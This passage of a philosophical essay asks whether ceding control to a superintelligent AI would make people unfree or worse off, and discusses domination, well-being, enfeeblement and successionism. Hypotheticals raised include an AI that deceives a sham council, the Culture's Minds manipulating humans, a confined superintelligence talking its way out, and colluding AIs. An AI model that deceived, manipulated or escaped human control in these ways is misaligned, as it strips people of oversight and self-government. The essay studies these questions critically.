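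Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which free citizens pass if they can look one another in the eye without reason to fear or defer to one another's power. Sparrow thinks people could not do this with a superintelligence, because they would have a strong incentive to please it, as dogs please the people who feed them. They would also struggle to plan while worrying about how it might react.

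The eyeball test adds less to the argument than it seems to. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, compare it to checking whether a child's measles spots have gone, which tells you about recovery only if the child had measles. Likewise, the eyeball test tells you whether people have enough protection against a power you already know somebody has. It can't establish that the power exists, because people may be fearful or deferential for other reasons. Sparrow says we could not look a superintelligence in the eye because we would not be its equals, but being less clever than somebody is different from being in their power. A clerk may feel stupid beside a brilliant colleague who has no power over her.

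### An AI that could never want to harm us

Designers might try to escape Sparrow's argument by permanently fixing an AI's aims. Sparrow considers a system that is certain never to act against people because it will never want to, and admits that this case pushes our ideas about liberty and free will to their limits. He still thinks people would be unfree, because the system could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if the system *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and is unsure whether a system with one would be an agent at all. He also warns that an AI's locked-in idea of what is good for people may come to differ from what people themselves think.

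Luck answers the point about agency by noting that you are still an agent even though you hopefully can't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun.

Pettit's own account is slightly more favourable to fixed aims than Sparrow suggests. Simpson explains that for Pettit, a check on someone's power normally has to come from outside, because a person who holds back out of kindness or principle might stop doing so. But Pettit makes an exception for an inner check that disables a person, as a phobia does. Suppose one landlord thinks it wrong to search his tenant's cellar, while another is too afraid of cellars to enter one. Only the first has the power to search. An AI that had learned to care about people would be like the first landlord, while an AI that was truly incapable of certain acts might be like the second. Since neither landlord ever enters the cellar, the tenant would have trouble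 telling which kind she had.

A disabling check also protects people only from what it covers. The landlord with the phobia can still raise the rent. An AI that could not harm people would still have the final say over everything that did not count as harm, and people would rely on its understanding of harm. Its designers could fix its aims in every area of life, but then people would live under rules they could not change. If the designers kept a way to change those aims, they would have power over everyone else.

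Philosophers dispute whether only an agent can dominate people or whether fixed rules can too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Václav Havel's example of a grocer in communist Czechoslovakia who puts the regime's slogans in his shop window, and who may be dominated by the whole system and not by any particular official. Even if only agents can dominate, an AI would probably count as one. Pettit requires only that a system reliably achieve some goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of them. He includes a team of lifeguards who follow ready-made plans, and says that they would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. The lifeguards would be no less powerful if the local council had written their plans.

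### Neighbours who could gang up

If unused power is enough for domination, people may be dominating one another all the time. Simpson imagines a slave with three kind masters. None of them could overpower him alone, but any two could together, so only their good will protects him. Simpson thinks everyone who lives among other people is in much the same position.

Simpson's example is a Dalit, a member of the group that India's caste system treated as untouchable, who draws water from a well that upper castes also use. Mobs lynched Dalits for this within living memory. Even if everyone in the village has since come to reject caste, they could still band together and attack him. Only their moral convictions stop them, so by Pettit's standard they still dominate him. The state can't solve the problem, because citizens who are strong enough to control a state are also strong enough to crush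 any one citizen. Simpson concludes that republican freedom is impossible and that people have to rely partly on one another's virtue. If so, it seems unfair to object to a benevolent AI on the grounds that people would have to rely on its virtue too.

Lovett and Pettit reply with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours acting together could attack her successfully, but even two who wanted to could not do it unless each knew that the other wanted to and both knew of a time and place to meet. Until then, they might acquire the power to attack her, but they do not have it. By contrast, white customers in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century dominated a Black customer even if nobody said a word, because each knew that the others would help to throw him out if anyone told him to leave.

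This reply seems to work against Simpson, and it makes Sparrow's argument more precise. A superintelligence would need no accomplice or meeting place, so it could have the power to interfere by itself. Weaker systems mostly would not have that power. A program that forecasts floods might become dangerous if somebody connected it to the banking system, but until then it dominates nobody. A superintelligence that people have confined to giving advice is a harder case. If it could talk its way out at any time, it already has the power to interfere and stays confined only by choice.

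Simpson's point about virtue is still partly right, because nobody can be entirely independent of other people's good will. But the man at the well and his neighbours all need one another to behave decently, whereas a superintelligence might need nothing from anybody.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose criticisms Pettit answers in his 2026 paper, thinks republicans have misidentified the complaint. He argues that people object to being the inferior of another natural person, and that ranking a person below a collective body such as a state is a kind of category mistake. If an AI ruler were more like a state than a person, his view might leave people with no complaint of inferiority. Pettit replies that people in servitude surely mind the master's power more than their own low rank. The pet comparison may be so effective because it appeals to both feelings. A dog has a low rank in the household,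 and its owner can sell it or have it put down.

### Power to contest, and several AIs

Pettit thinks that a government's interference is not arbitrary if people can effectively contest it. A friendly AI might choose to publish its proposals, listen to objections and change its mind, but it could later stop doing so. Sparrow thinks that listening to reasons is only half of what freedom requires. Those in power must also be "hostage to reason", so that citizens who remain unconvinced can stop them, in the last resort by overthrowing them.

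Rost thinks the usual republican remedies for domination would fail if an AI were far enough ahead of people in ability. Republicans recommend narrowing a dominating institution's mandate, improving oversight or replacing its officials. But if an AI dominates people because it is so much more capable, rewriting its mandate doesn't remove the cause. Rost doubts that Pettit's idea of contesting power simply extends to this case, since Pettit did not design it for an opponent that far outperforms everyone contesting its decisions.

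People might do better with several AIs that could restrain one another. Altman favours several competing AI efforts, according to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, though his worry was about one person, company or country becoming too powerful. Whether such a balance could make people free depends on who must control the power over them. Lovett and Pettit report that some republicans think people must do this themselves, directly or indirectly, while others would accept control by allies or by well-designed laws.

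On the stricter view, a balance between AIs doesn't help much. Simpson describes a slave with one hostile master and two kind ones. The hostile master can do nothing unless one of the others joins him. Simpson thinks the two kind masters clearly dominate the slave, because either could ruin him by a change of heart. People protected from one AI by two others would be in the same position. On the looser view, they might be free if the protectors were reliable allies. But the jogger in the park is safe partly because her neighbours would find it risky and awkward to sound one another out about attacking her. AI systems that could message one another instantly might form a gang far more easily, particularly if they were copies of the same model. A balance between AIs would therefore be more convincing if people could tip it themselves, for example by withholding something all the systems needed.

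### God, parents and Kant

Luck accepts nearly all of Sparrow's reasoning but denies that people should always want to avoid domination. He points out that the same reasoning seems to show that nobody should want God to exist, because God could interfere at will, people could not overthrow him, and they could hardly look him in the eye as an equal. Anyone who would welcome a good God must therefore think some domination is acceptable.

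Some philosophers would accept Luck's conclusion about God. Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God. Luck's comparison of AI to God also makes AI look better than it is. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's definition, on which God's goodness follows from knowing everything and being free of irrational influences, whereas an AI's goodness would depend on how well a company had trained it.

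Luck has a better argument that doesn't involve God. Suppose humanity uses a friendly AI to become immensely rich, grows decadent and fearful, and decides to wipe out every alien civilisation that might one day threaten it. An AI that could never act against human interests would have to let this happen. Luck would prefer one that stepped in. He concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be while something remains able to stop them for the right reasons. This is a good reason to want somebody to be able to prevent atrocities, but that is a small part of governing, and the argument would not justify giving the same AI the final say over schools and pensions.

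Luck's other example is parents. He cites Anca Gheaus, who argued in 2021 that parents should have some unchecked power over their children, because removing all of it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. She also thinks that parents should dominate their children as little as possible. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, not to liken adults to children. But parents' power is acceptable largely because young children can't run their own lives and will grow up. Good parents prepare their children to live without them, and a court can remove a child from parents who abuse their power. People under a permanent AI guardian would never become independent of it, and no court could remove them from its care.

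In his 1793 essay on theory and practice, Immanuel Kant attacked benevolent rulers who treat their subjects like children, as if they cannot tell what is good for them and must wait for the ruler to decide how they ought to be happy. He called this "the greatest despotism thinkable". His objection did not depend on the ruler being cruel or mistaken, because he thought people should be free to seek happiness in their own way, as long as they leave others free to do the same. It would apply to an AI that closed a baker's shop because it had correctly judged that she would be happier as a nurse.

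Kant's objection to paternal government would not apply to an AI that only stopped people from attacking others, because he thought that a state may use force to protect freedom. He would also have disagreed with Sparrow that a free people must be able to overthrow its rulers. In the same essay, he denied that subjects may ever resist the head of state by force, even if he breaks the original contract with them, and left them only the freedom to criticise him in print. So someone could accept everything Kant wrote against paternal government without objecting to an all-powerful AI that kept order, allowed criticism and let people make their own mistakes.

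Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) reply to Luck in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"* that rightful domination by a superintelligent AI is a highly problematic idea even if people understand how the AI works, and more so if they don't. People who didn't understand it would find it especially difficult to know whether it was interfering for the right reasons. Luck also isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power. He claims only that if it were, the loss of freedom would not be enough to make its existence bad.

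### Building it and handing it power

Sparrow allows that in some circumstances people perhaps should agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks they should see that prospect as a threat, not a promise. On his argument, then, losing freedom is a very serious harm, but people could have good reason to accept it. Someone who was certain that the alternative was extinction could accept his whole argument and still choose the AI.

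The argument also depends less on whether people hand over control than on whether an AI could take it. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence that nobody could restrain, but every government refuses to give it any authority and it only answers medical questions. If it could take over the hospitals whenever it chose, then by Sparrow's reasoning it already dominates everyone, and the governments' refusal came too late to prevent this. By contrast, modest software that runs a city's drains does not dominate the city if the city could switch it off and send in engineers.

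The budget system in the city whose veto exists only on paper has uncontrolled power in Pettit's sense, even though it is not a superintelligence. It decides which libraries stay open, and nobody can effectively contest its decisions. That power comes from how the city has set up its institutions, so the ordinary republican remedy of reforming them could still work. If Sparrow's argument succeeds, it is a reason against any handover that people could not reverse. It is also a reason against building any AI too powerful for humans to check, even if nobody ever hands it control.

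OpenAI's proposal to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people comes close to meeting Sparrow's standard. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman would let the limits rise as human capabilities grow and as confidence in safety measures increases. Growth in human capabilities would be a good reason to raise the limits by Sparrow's standard, because more capable people could check a more capable AI. Confidence in safety measures would be a good reason only if it meant confidence that people could stop the system, since a slave can be confident that a kind master will never hurt him and still not be free.

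## Whether people could live well without being in charge

An unfree person can still be healthy, loved and content. Someone might agree with Pettit and Sparrow about domination and still choose a comfortable life under an AI over a harder one under elected politicians. Whether that choice is sensible depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from moral goodness, since giving to charity may be morally good without being good for the giver. Similarly, handing control to an AI could wrong people without making them worse off.

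The baker in the city with no veto has lower rates, better buses and plenty of choice about her own life, but no say in how the city is run. Theories of welfare differ on whether having no say makes her life worse.

### Four theories of a good life

*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes a now-standard division of theories of well-being from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists think the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire theorists think it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective-list theorists think certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Some philosophers add a fourth view, perfectionism, on which a good life consists in the excellent use of characteristic human capacities.

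A hedonist would say that the baker has lost nothing unless having no say makes her unhappy. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its length and intensity, which seems to imply that an oyster with faint pleasures could have a better life than a person if it lived long enough. Mill tried to avoid this by also ranking pleasures by quality, as judged by people who had experienced both kinds. A defender of self-government might claim that running one's own city is one of the higher pleasures. Mill's judges would then have to be people who had both governed and been governed well by others, and it is far from obvious that they would prefer governing.

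On a desire theory, whether the handover makes the baker's life worse depends on what she wants. A desire is fulfilled when the thing she wants happens, whether or not she finds out. The handover doesn't make her life worse if she only ever wanted good buses, but if she wants the people of her city to govern themselves, it does, even on days when she never thinks about it. Parfit doubted that every desire should count. He imagined meeting a stranger with a serious illness, wanting her to recover, and never hearing of her again. If the stranger does recover, it seems odd to say that his life has gone better. Some desire theorists therefore count only desires about one's own life, and it is hard to say whether wanting one's city to govern itself is such a desire.

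*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper arguing that AI should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them, gives typical items on an objective list: meaningful relationships, personal autonomy, significant accomplishments, and a deep understanding of oneself and the world. The baker can have all of these. A philosopher could add a share in governing to the list, but someone who doubted that it was good for people would ask why it belonged there.

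Perfectionism gives the clearest reason to think that people who have no part in governing are missing something. Aristotle thought that humans were political animals, and he defined a citizen as someone who shares in judging and holding office. Arguing with strangers about what to do together, and then living with the result, uses abilities that running a bakery does not. But a baker can use most of those abilities in helping to run a trade association or a choir. Perfectionists who insist on a share in government itself would also have to say, as some would, that nearly everyone in history lived a stunted life, since few people had such a share before the last two centuries.

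### The experience machine

Under every theory here except hedonism, a life could feel perfect and still lack something. The best-known argument for this is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats his 1989 version as better because it closes some loopholes. In that version, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, everyone else may use one too, and people who enter do so for life and forget having chosen it. If only pleasure mattered, people should want to plug in, but most say they wouldn't.

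The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were simply reluctant to leave the life they had. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, then asked whether they would like to unplug. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were really in a maximum security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

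Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested Nozick's original question and then a version meant to remove its biases. In that version, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his best experiences were in the machine. Participants said which life would be best for Boris from now on. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that both lives would be equally happy. The percentages who favoured reality were as follows.

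| Choice | Favoured reality |
|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | 84 |
| Leave a machine for an unknown life | 54 |
| Leave a machine for prison | 13 |
| Leave a machine for wealth in Monaco | 50 |
| Boris, with a more enjoyable life in the machine | 45 |
| Boris, with equally happy lives | 90 |

De Brigard attributed his results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. The prison result is weak evidence for this, because people have good reason to avoid prison. The Monaco result is more striking, since half the group turned down a millionaire's life to stay where they were. But he had only 24 students in each group, and leaving the machine would have meant losing everyone they knew.

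Weijers's results suggest that status quo bias explains only part of the original response. The share choosing the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's question and the final version about Boris. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), the slides from a later talk, attributes 16 of those points to removing irrelevant factors, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to neutralising the status quo. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce status quo bias, so the bias could account for as many as 24 of the 40 points. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as an explanation and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

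Rowland thinks Weijers's version was biased against reality because the machine offered much more pleasure, and someone who values reality could still think that enough extra pleasure outweighs it. When he made the pleasure equal, 73 of 81 people chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes the result as badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference. A better objection is that people gave up no pleasure by choosing reality in his version, so anyone who thought there was even a small chance that reality mattered would choose it. The result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much.

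People may also refuse the machine because they would lose their families. In later experiments, Weijers found that 42 per cent of 140 American adults thought they should accept a place in a machine. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68 per cent thought they should accept.

If an AI governed, the baker would still have her family, and her bread and customers would be real, so most of what people dislike about the experience machine would not apply to her. The machine is more like a city with a sham council, where the councillors argue, vote and celebrate their victories, but the AI ignores their decisions and tells them it has carried them out. Their lives would feel the same as if they really governed. If Rowland's participants are right that a real life is better than an equally happy illusion, something would be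 missing from the councillors' lives, and the AI could not replace it by making the illusion more convincing. An AI that openly governed by itself would at least not deceive people in this way.

If people favour whatever they are used to, they will tend to overrate the system they grew up under, whether that is self-government or rule by an AI. Even strong dread of a handover is therefore fairly weak evidence that life after it would be bad.

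### One vote in 60 million

Even if control is good for people, the baker may have lost very little of it, because she never had much. A week before the 2008 US presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated how likely one vote was to decide it. They multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for victory by the chance that the state's vote would then be tied. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a vote was most likely to matter, the chance was about 1 in 10 million. At the average odds, someone who voted in fifteen presidential elections over sixty years would have about a 1 in 4 million chance of deciding any of them.

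Most people already live under a government that would be the same if they personally had never voted, and many of them live well. If an AI took over the presidency, average Americans would lose what little power they have to choose who governs. A citizen might reasonably care much more about her job, her health and her children, which she can influence a good deal.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks a tiny chance of deciding an election can still be worth a lot. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) quotes a note in which he argues that, unless an election is a foregone conclusion, the chance can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. In a larger electorate, each vote is less likely to decide the result, but the result affects more people, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Suppose the better candidate would be worth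 $100 to each of 300 million Americans, or $30 billion altogether. A 1 in 60 million chance of electing that candidate is then worth $500. This is a good reason to vote but a weak argument against handing control to AI, because nearly all of the $500 goes to other people, and they would gain more from an AI if it governed better than either candidate.

A better reply is that the figure measures the control each person has alone and misses the control people have together. An individual voter has almost no control over who becomes president, but the voters together have complete control. If an AI took over, they would lose all of it, and adding up each voter's small loss would not show this.

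It is harder to explain why losing collective control would make any particular person's life worse. Perhaps people value taking part in something they could not do alone. A singer in a choir of a hundred knows the audience would not notice if she stayed at home, but the concert is still partly her achievement, and she might not want to replace it with a recording that sounded better. Citizens who help abolish an unjust law can feel the same way. But many people never vote or join anything, and this explanation does not show that they would lose much.

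Equal votes also give people equal standing. Women who were denied the vote in the nineteenth century lost only a tiny chance of deciding an election, but they were right to resent their exclusion, because the law treated them as less fit to govern than men. Their complaint depended on other people having the vote, though, and nobody would have it if an AI governed.

The presidential figure also understates how much control people have. A vote counts for more in a small election, and the baker could once have stood for the council or organised her neighbours to save a library branch. Collective control also protects personal agency. If an AI began to restrict which shops could open, a baker with no vote would have to rely on its goodwill, whereas councillors who want to be re-elected have a reason to listen to her. So even someone who cares only about her own life has a reason to want a share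 in governing, unless she is very sure of the AI.

### The psychology of control

Psychologists have a good deal of evidence that people do better when they feel in control, but most of it concerns control over their own daily lives. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness, or connection with others. By autonomy, they mean acting in a way that one endorses, which is different from acting without help. A patient is autonomous in this sense if she follows her doctor's advice because she agrees with it, rather than because the doctor shamed her.

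On this theory, people could let an AI make many decisions without becoming less autonomous, as long as they endorsed the arrangement. AI rule need not harm their relationships either. Their need for competence is more at risk, because people meet it by doing difficult things well, and an AI that removed every difficulty would leave them fewer chances to do so.

Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin's experiment in a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut, is probably the best-known study of control. The home's administrator told residents on the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves, and let them arrange their rooms, choose a film night and pick a plant to look after. Residents on the second floor heard that the staff were responsible for them, and were given plants that the nurses watered.

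The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* gives the residents' ratings of their own happiness one week before the talk and three weeks after it. The average rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. The difference between these changes was statistically significant but only about half a point on a scale that ran to eight. Another entry in the database lists 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51 per cent.

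The study is famous largely because of a follow-up by Rodin and Langer (1977), which found that eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 residents in the fourth-floor group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second-floor group. But if the talks had made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in eleven. The journal also published an erratum in 1978. The researchers had assigned treatments to whole floors, so a kinder nurse or a flu outbreak on one floor could have affected the result.

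In a study by Richard Schulz (1976), students visited residents of a retirement home, and some residents could decide when the visits took place and how long they lasted. These residents did better than those whose visitors came at random, but no better than those who only knew in advance when to expect a visit. Predictability may therefore have mattered as much as control, and a reliable AI could provide plenty of predictability. When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up the residents after the visits had ended, those who had benefited had declined, while the others had not. If that result generalises, taking control away from people who have enjoyed it may be worse for them than never giving it to them, although a study of 40 people in one home is weak evidence for predictions about society.

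Even if all these findings are sound, they provide little evidence about collective control. The administrator in Connecticut kept running the nursing home. The residents on the fourth floor could choose their furniture, but they could not change the budget, the staff or the rules, and the administrator could have withdrawn their choices the next day. They became slightly happier while in much the same position as people under a benevolent AI that left them free to run their own lives.

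The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer (2000) studied whether collective control affects life satisfaction in Switzerland, where voters in some cantons have more power to decide laws directly. They found that, among about 6,000 residents, those in the more democratic cantons were more satisfied with their lives. Foreigners, who live under the same laws but cannot vote on them, benefited less, which suggests that people enjoy taking part as well as being governed well. But a study by David Dorn and colleagues (2008) found no robust relationship between direct democracy and satisfaction after allowing for cultural differences between the cantons. The psychological case against handing control to AI is therefore strong if the AI would make people's personal decisions, but weak if it would only replace their governments.

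### Life in the Culture

In his Culture novels, Iain M. Banks imagined a society in which people have lived alongside far more capable machines for thousands of years. Superintelligent Minds run the ships and cities. Nobody needs money, people live in good health for about four hundred years, and glands in their brains release pleasant drugs on demand. Banks wrote in an essay about the Culture that its citizens could call a vote on any issue, and that each had one vote. But the Minds understand far more than the humans do, and manipulate them when it suits their plans, so human control there looks a lot like the council's paper veto.

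Banks gave these people one desire their society could not satisfy from within, which he called "the urge not to feel useless". They deal with it through Contact, an organisation that studies less advanced civilisations and sometimes intervenes to improve them.

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky criticises the Culture, although he grants that its people are mostly happy. They play complicated games that have no lasting consequences. They don't solve their own problems, because a Mind will tell them how to get whatever they want. They don't seem to grow any wiser in four hundred years. His main objection is that the Minds have taken over the role of main character. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in the Narnia books, who could have defeated the White Witch without the four children who are supposed to be the heroes. Good works can't solve the problem, because the Minds could do them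 better and faster.

Yudkowsky asks readers whether they would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds. Many probably would. But this comparison has the same limitation as Rowland's, because in both, people lose nothing else by giving up the Minds. Someone could prefer to live without them, other things being equal, and still gladly accept them for an extra three hundred years of life.

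The idea of a main character also fits novels better than ordinary life. Hardly anyone has ever been a main character in their civilisation's history, but the baker is the main character in her own life, and the Minds would not necessarily change that. Yudkowsky may be right that people would feel overshadowed if superintelligent beings were their neighbours, but that is an argument about how close the Minds should be, and he says designers could keep them off people's "playing field".

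Yudkowsky's preferred alternative is for humans to grow gradually into Minds themselves and decide later what other beings to create. One reader objected that somebody would want to grow as fast as possible and would soon overshadow everyone else, so the problem would return with a human in the Minds' place. Another argued that the Culture's humans need the Minds to protect them from people who want power. Both objections show that people might not get the more heroic life he prefers by doing without the Minds, though neither shows that life under the Minds would be good.

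### Purpose when nothing needs doing

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) takes the same worry further by imagining a "solved world", where technology could do anything that people now do for practical reasons. Losing paid work would be the easier change. People could still exercise, shop and bring up children, but each activity would lose at least part of its point if a pill could keep them just as fit, an AI could choose better clothes for them, and a robot could be a more patient parent.

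Bostrom thinks much of what makes life good would remain. People could still feel pleasure, have rich and interesting experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they try to get a ball into a hole using only clubs. They could also have purposes that come from their ties to other people. For example, a man who promised his grandmother that he would tend her grave himself could not keep that promise by having a machine do it, even if the machine did it better.

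In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher welcomes the end of most paid work, but fears that automation would cut the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. People would become moral patients who receive benefits, rather than moral agents who bring them about. His solution relies heavily on games, which the philosopher Bernard Suits defined as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Danaher calls this a virtual utopia because little outside the games would depend on them. Unlike people in Nozick's experience machine, the players would have real opponents and develop real skills.

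Chess gives some support to Danaher's view, since people still devote their lives to the game even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But games may not replace everything that people value about useful work. Udell, writing on a forum, argues that leaving some problems unsolved for people's benefit would defeat the purpose of solving them, because people do little practical good by removing a danger that machines left in place at their request. A nurse would be horrified to learn that the hospital could have cured all her patients overnight but had kept them ill so that she could feel needed. Udell allows that there could still be plenty of meaning if a person's significance can lie in their place in their local culture.

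Bostrom's and Danaher's worries about purpose depend on what machines can do, and only indirectly on who is in charge. Refusing a handover would not solve the problem, because humans could keep the final say over everything and still have nothing useful to do. People under an AI government could even have more to do than people who governed themselves, if it forbade machines from doing certain jobs.

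Taking part in government might help people live well, because governing is one of the few useful tasks they could reasonably want to keep for themselves. An AI could design a better bridge than any engineer, and people would gain little by insisting on the worse one. But when residents decide what kind of city they want, making the decision themselves is part of the point, so a correct prediction of their decision would be no substitute. The debate would also give them something to do that had real consequences. This would work only if the AI followed their decisions, since a council it ignored would be just another game for its members.

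### Enfeeblement

People who stopped making decisions might become unable to make them. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this enfeeblement. Every generation has had to teach the next how to run civilisation, or the knowledge would have been lost. If machines could run it, that teaching would no longer be necessary. Each student might sensibly decide not to spend years learning to do what a machine could already do, but if all students did the same, humanity would lose the ability to manage without the machines. Russell thinks the remedy would have to be cultural, because better software would not make people want to learn.

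Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that people who relied on AI to make decisions would lose the skills they stopped using, even if the AI acted entirely in their interests. As the AI improved, its decisions would turn out better than their own, so they would ask it what to eat, whom to date and which job to take. He cites a survey by Microsoft researchers of 319 people who used generative AI at work, in which those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey relied on self-reports and can't show whether AI weakened people's skills or only spared them effort on easy tasks. He also cites a student who could no longer spell without autocorrect, and another who did not think that having such systems made his mind any worse.

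Whether enfeeblement is bad for people depends partly on one's theory of welfare. A perfectionist would count the loss of judgement as a harm in itself. A hedonist would mind only if it led to suffering, for example if the machines broke down and nobody could repair them, as in E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909). Many skills are also not worth keeping. Most people today cannot shoe a horse, and their lives are no worse for it. The ability to decide what one wants is different, because people need it to judge whether anything else, including the AI, is serving them well.

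Krook goes further, claiming that no reward can adequately compensate for losing autonomy. He compares people under a benevolent AI to the "happy slaves" whom defenders of American slavery described, and quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, as saying that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass's remark shows that comfortable observers can badly misjudge whether the people they rule are content, but it does not show that people without autonomy can never be happy. Slaves had many reasons to be miserable besides their lack of choice.

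Krook's scenario also contains a tension, because if no benefit could make up for losing autonomy, an AI that acted in people's best interests would not let them lose it. It might decline to choose someone's career for her, or make her work through the decision first. Krook imagines a self-driving car that refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday because it is raining. Friendship is worth some risk, and a car designed to serve her whole life would account for that, so the example is about an AI with too narrow an idea of her good. But a company competing for customers might find that people prefer an AI that simply tells them what to do, as some Claude users seem to.

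He also compares a handover to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to manage the affairs of someone it considers incapable. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. Her father gained control of her money, work and daily schedule, while she kept recording and touring. Her case shows how painful it can be to lose control over one's own life, but the baker still has that control. The case is therefore a good warning against letting an AI run people's lives, but a much poorer guide to what would happen if it only ran their governments.

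Enfeeblement could eventually connect the two. Residents who had left every public decision to an AI for fifty years might manage their private lives well and still have no idea how to run a city. If the AI then began to interfere in their private lives, they would need political skills that nobody had taught them. Spears had managed her own affairs before the court stepped in, so she knew what she was asking for when she told the judge she wanted her life back, but people born after a handover would have no earlier life to remember.

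## Whether it matters that humans inherit the future

Some writers ask whether it would matter if there were eventually no people, provided that AI systems at least as valuable had replaced them. The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave the name "successionism" to the view that it would not. *Alignment and succession*, an essay by a critic of this view, separates two versions. "Control successionism" is the view that human judgement should not steer the future. A city governed by an AI that humans cannot veto has already gone a long way towards this, even if it is still full of people. "Experiential successionism" is the view that a universe in which only AIs had experiences could be good, and perhaps better than a human one.

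### Machines as children

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that culture was already replacing genes as the main thing people pass on, and he thought machines would eventually carry it better than bodies do. He also described how a person might become a machine. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of the patient's brain, writes a program that behaves as the layer did, lets the patient check that nothing feels different, and removes the tissue. It repeats this until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer. Moravec thought the patient would survive because he took a person to be a pattern rather than a body.

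Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes Moravec as saying he is less alarmed than many people because he regards future machines as "our progeny". Parents rarely see it as a defeat that their children will outlive them. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, associates Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil with a dream of freeing the mind from a body that has to die. But only someone whose own mind is transferred, like the surgeon's patient, would escape death this way. People who leave mind children behind would still die.

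The comparison with children is also weaker than it sounds. One couple's child doesn't stop the neighbours from having children, but machines that replaced humanity would replace everyone's descendants. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes a 2018 passage in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought it just as accurate to compare AIs to corporations. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe pursuing some machine equivalent of profit, and it is far from obvious that anyone should be proud of it.

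Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on machine learning, has argued since a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should prepare for their successors and welcome them. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking succession inevitable:

1. No government or organisation dominates the world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
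3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four, but the first and last seem open to doubt. States can restrain themselves without a world government, as they did in 1987 when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The most intelligent people in a country seldom run it, though the gap between humans and chimpanzees is a better guide to superintelligence than the gaps among humans. Sutton's conclusion also covers more than replacement by machines, because he predicts succession to AI or to "augmented humans". His prediction would come true if the baker's descendants improved their own brains and stayed in charge.

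Even if succession is inevitable, it might still be bad, so Sutton needs other reasons to welcome it. He thinks understanding intelligence would complete a project thousands of years old. He also divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, life and now designed things. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, while designed minds could understand and redesign themselves. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he expects the outcome to be an "unalloyed good", though he told Patel that some outcomes could be bad. But a later stage of the universe isn't necessarily a better one, since the last will probably be a very long one in which every star has burned out.

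Patel objected that kinship is not enough. Nazis were human, and people who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would not happily give them power. He added that a Russian tired of the tsar would have been wise to ask what kind of change was on offer before supporting it. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over the world, and that they should concentrate on their own lives and families rather than feel entitled to control the future. When Patel compared AI to children whom parents teach to be honest, Sutton wondered whether any values are universal, but agreed that change should be voluntary.

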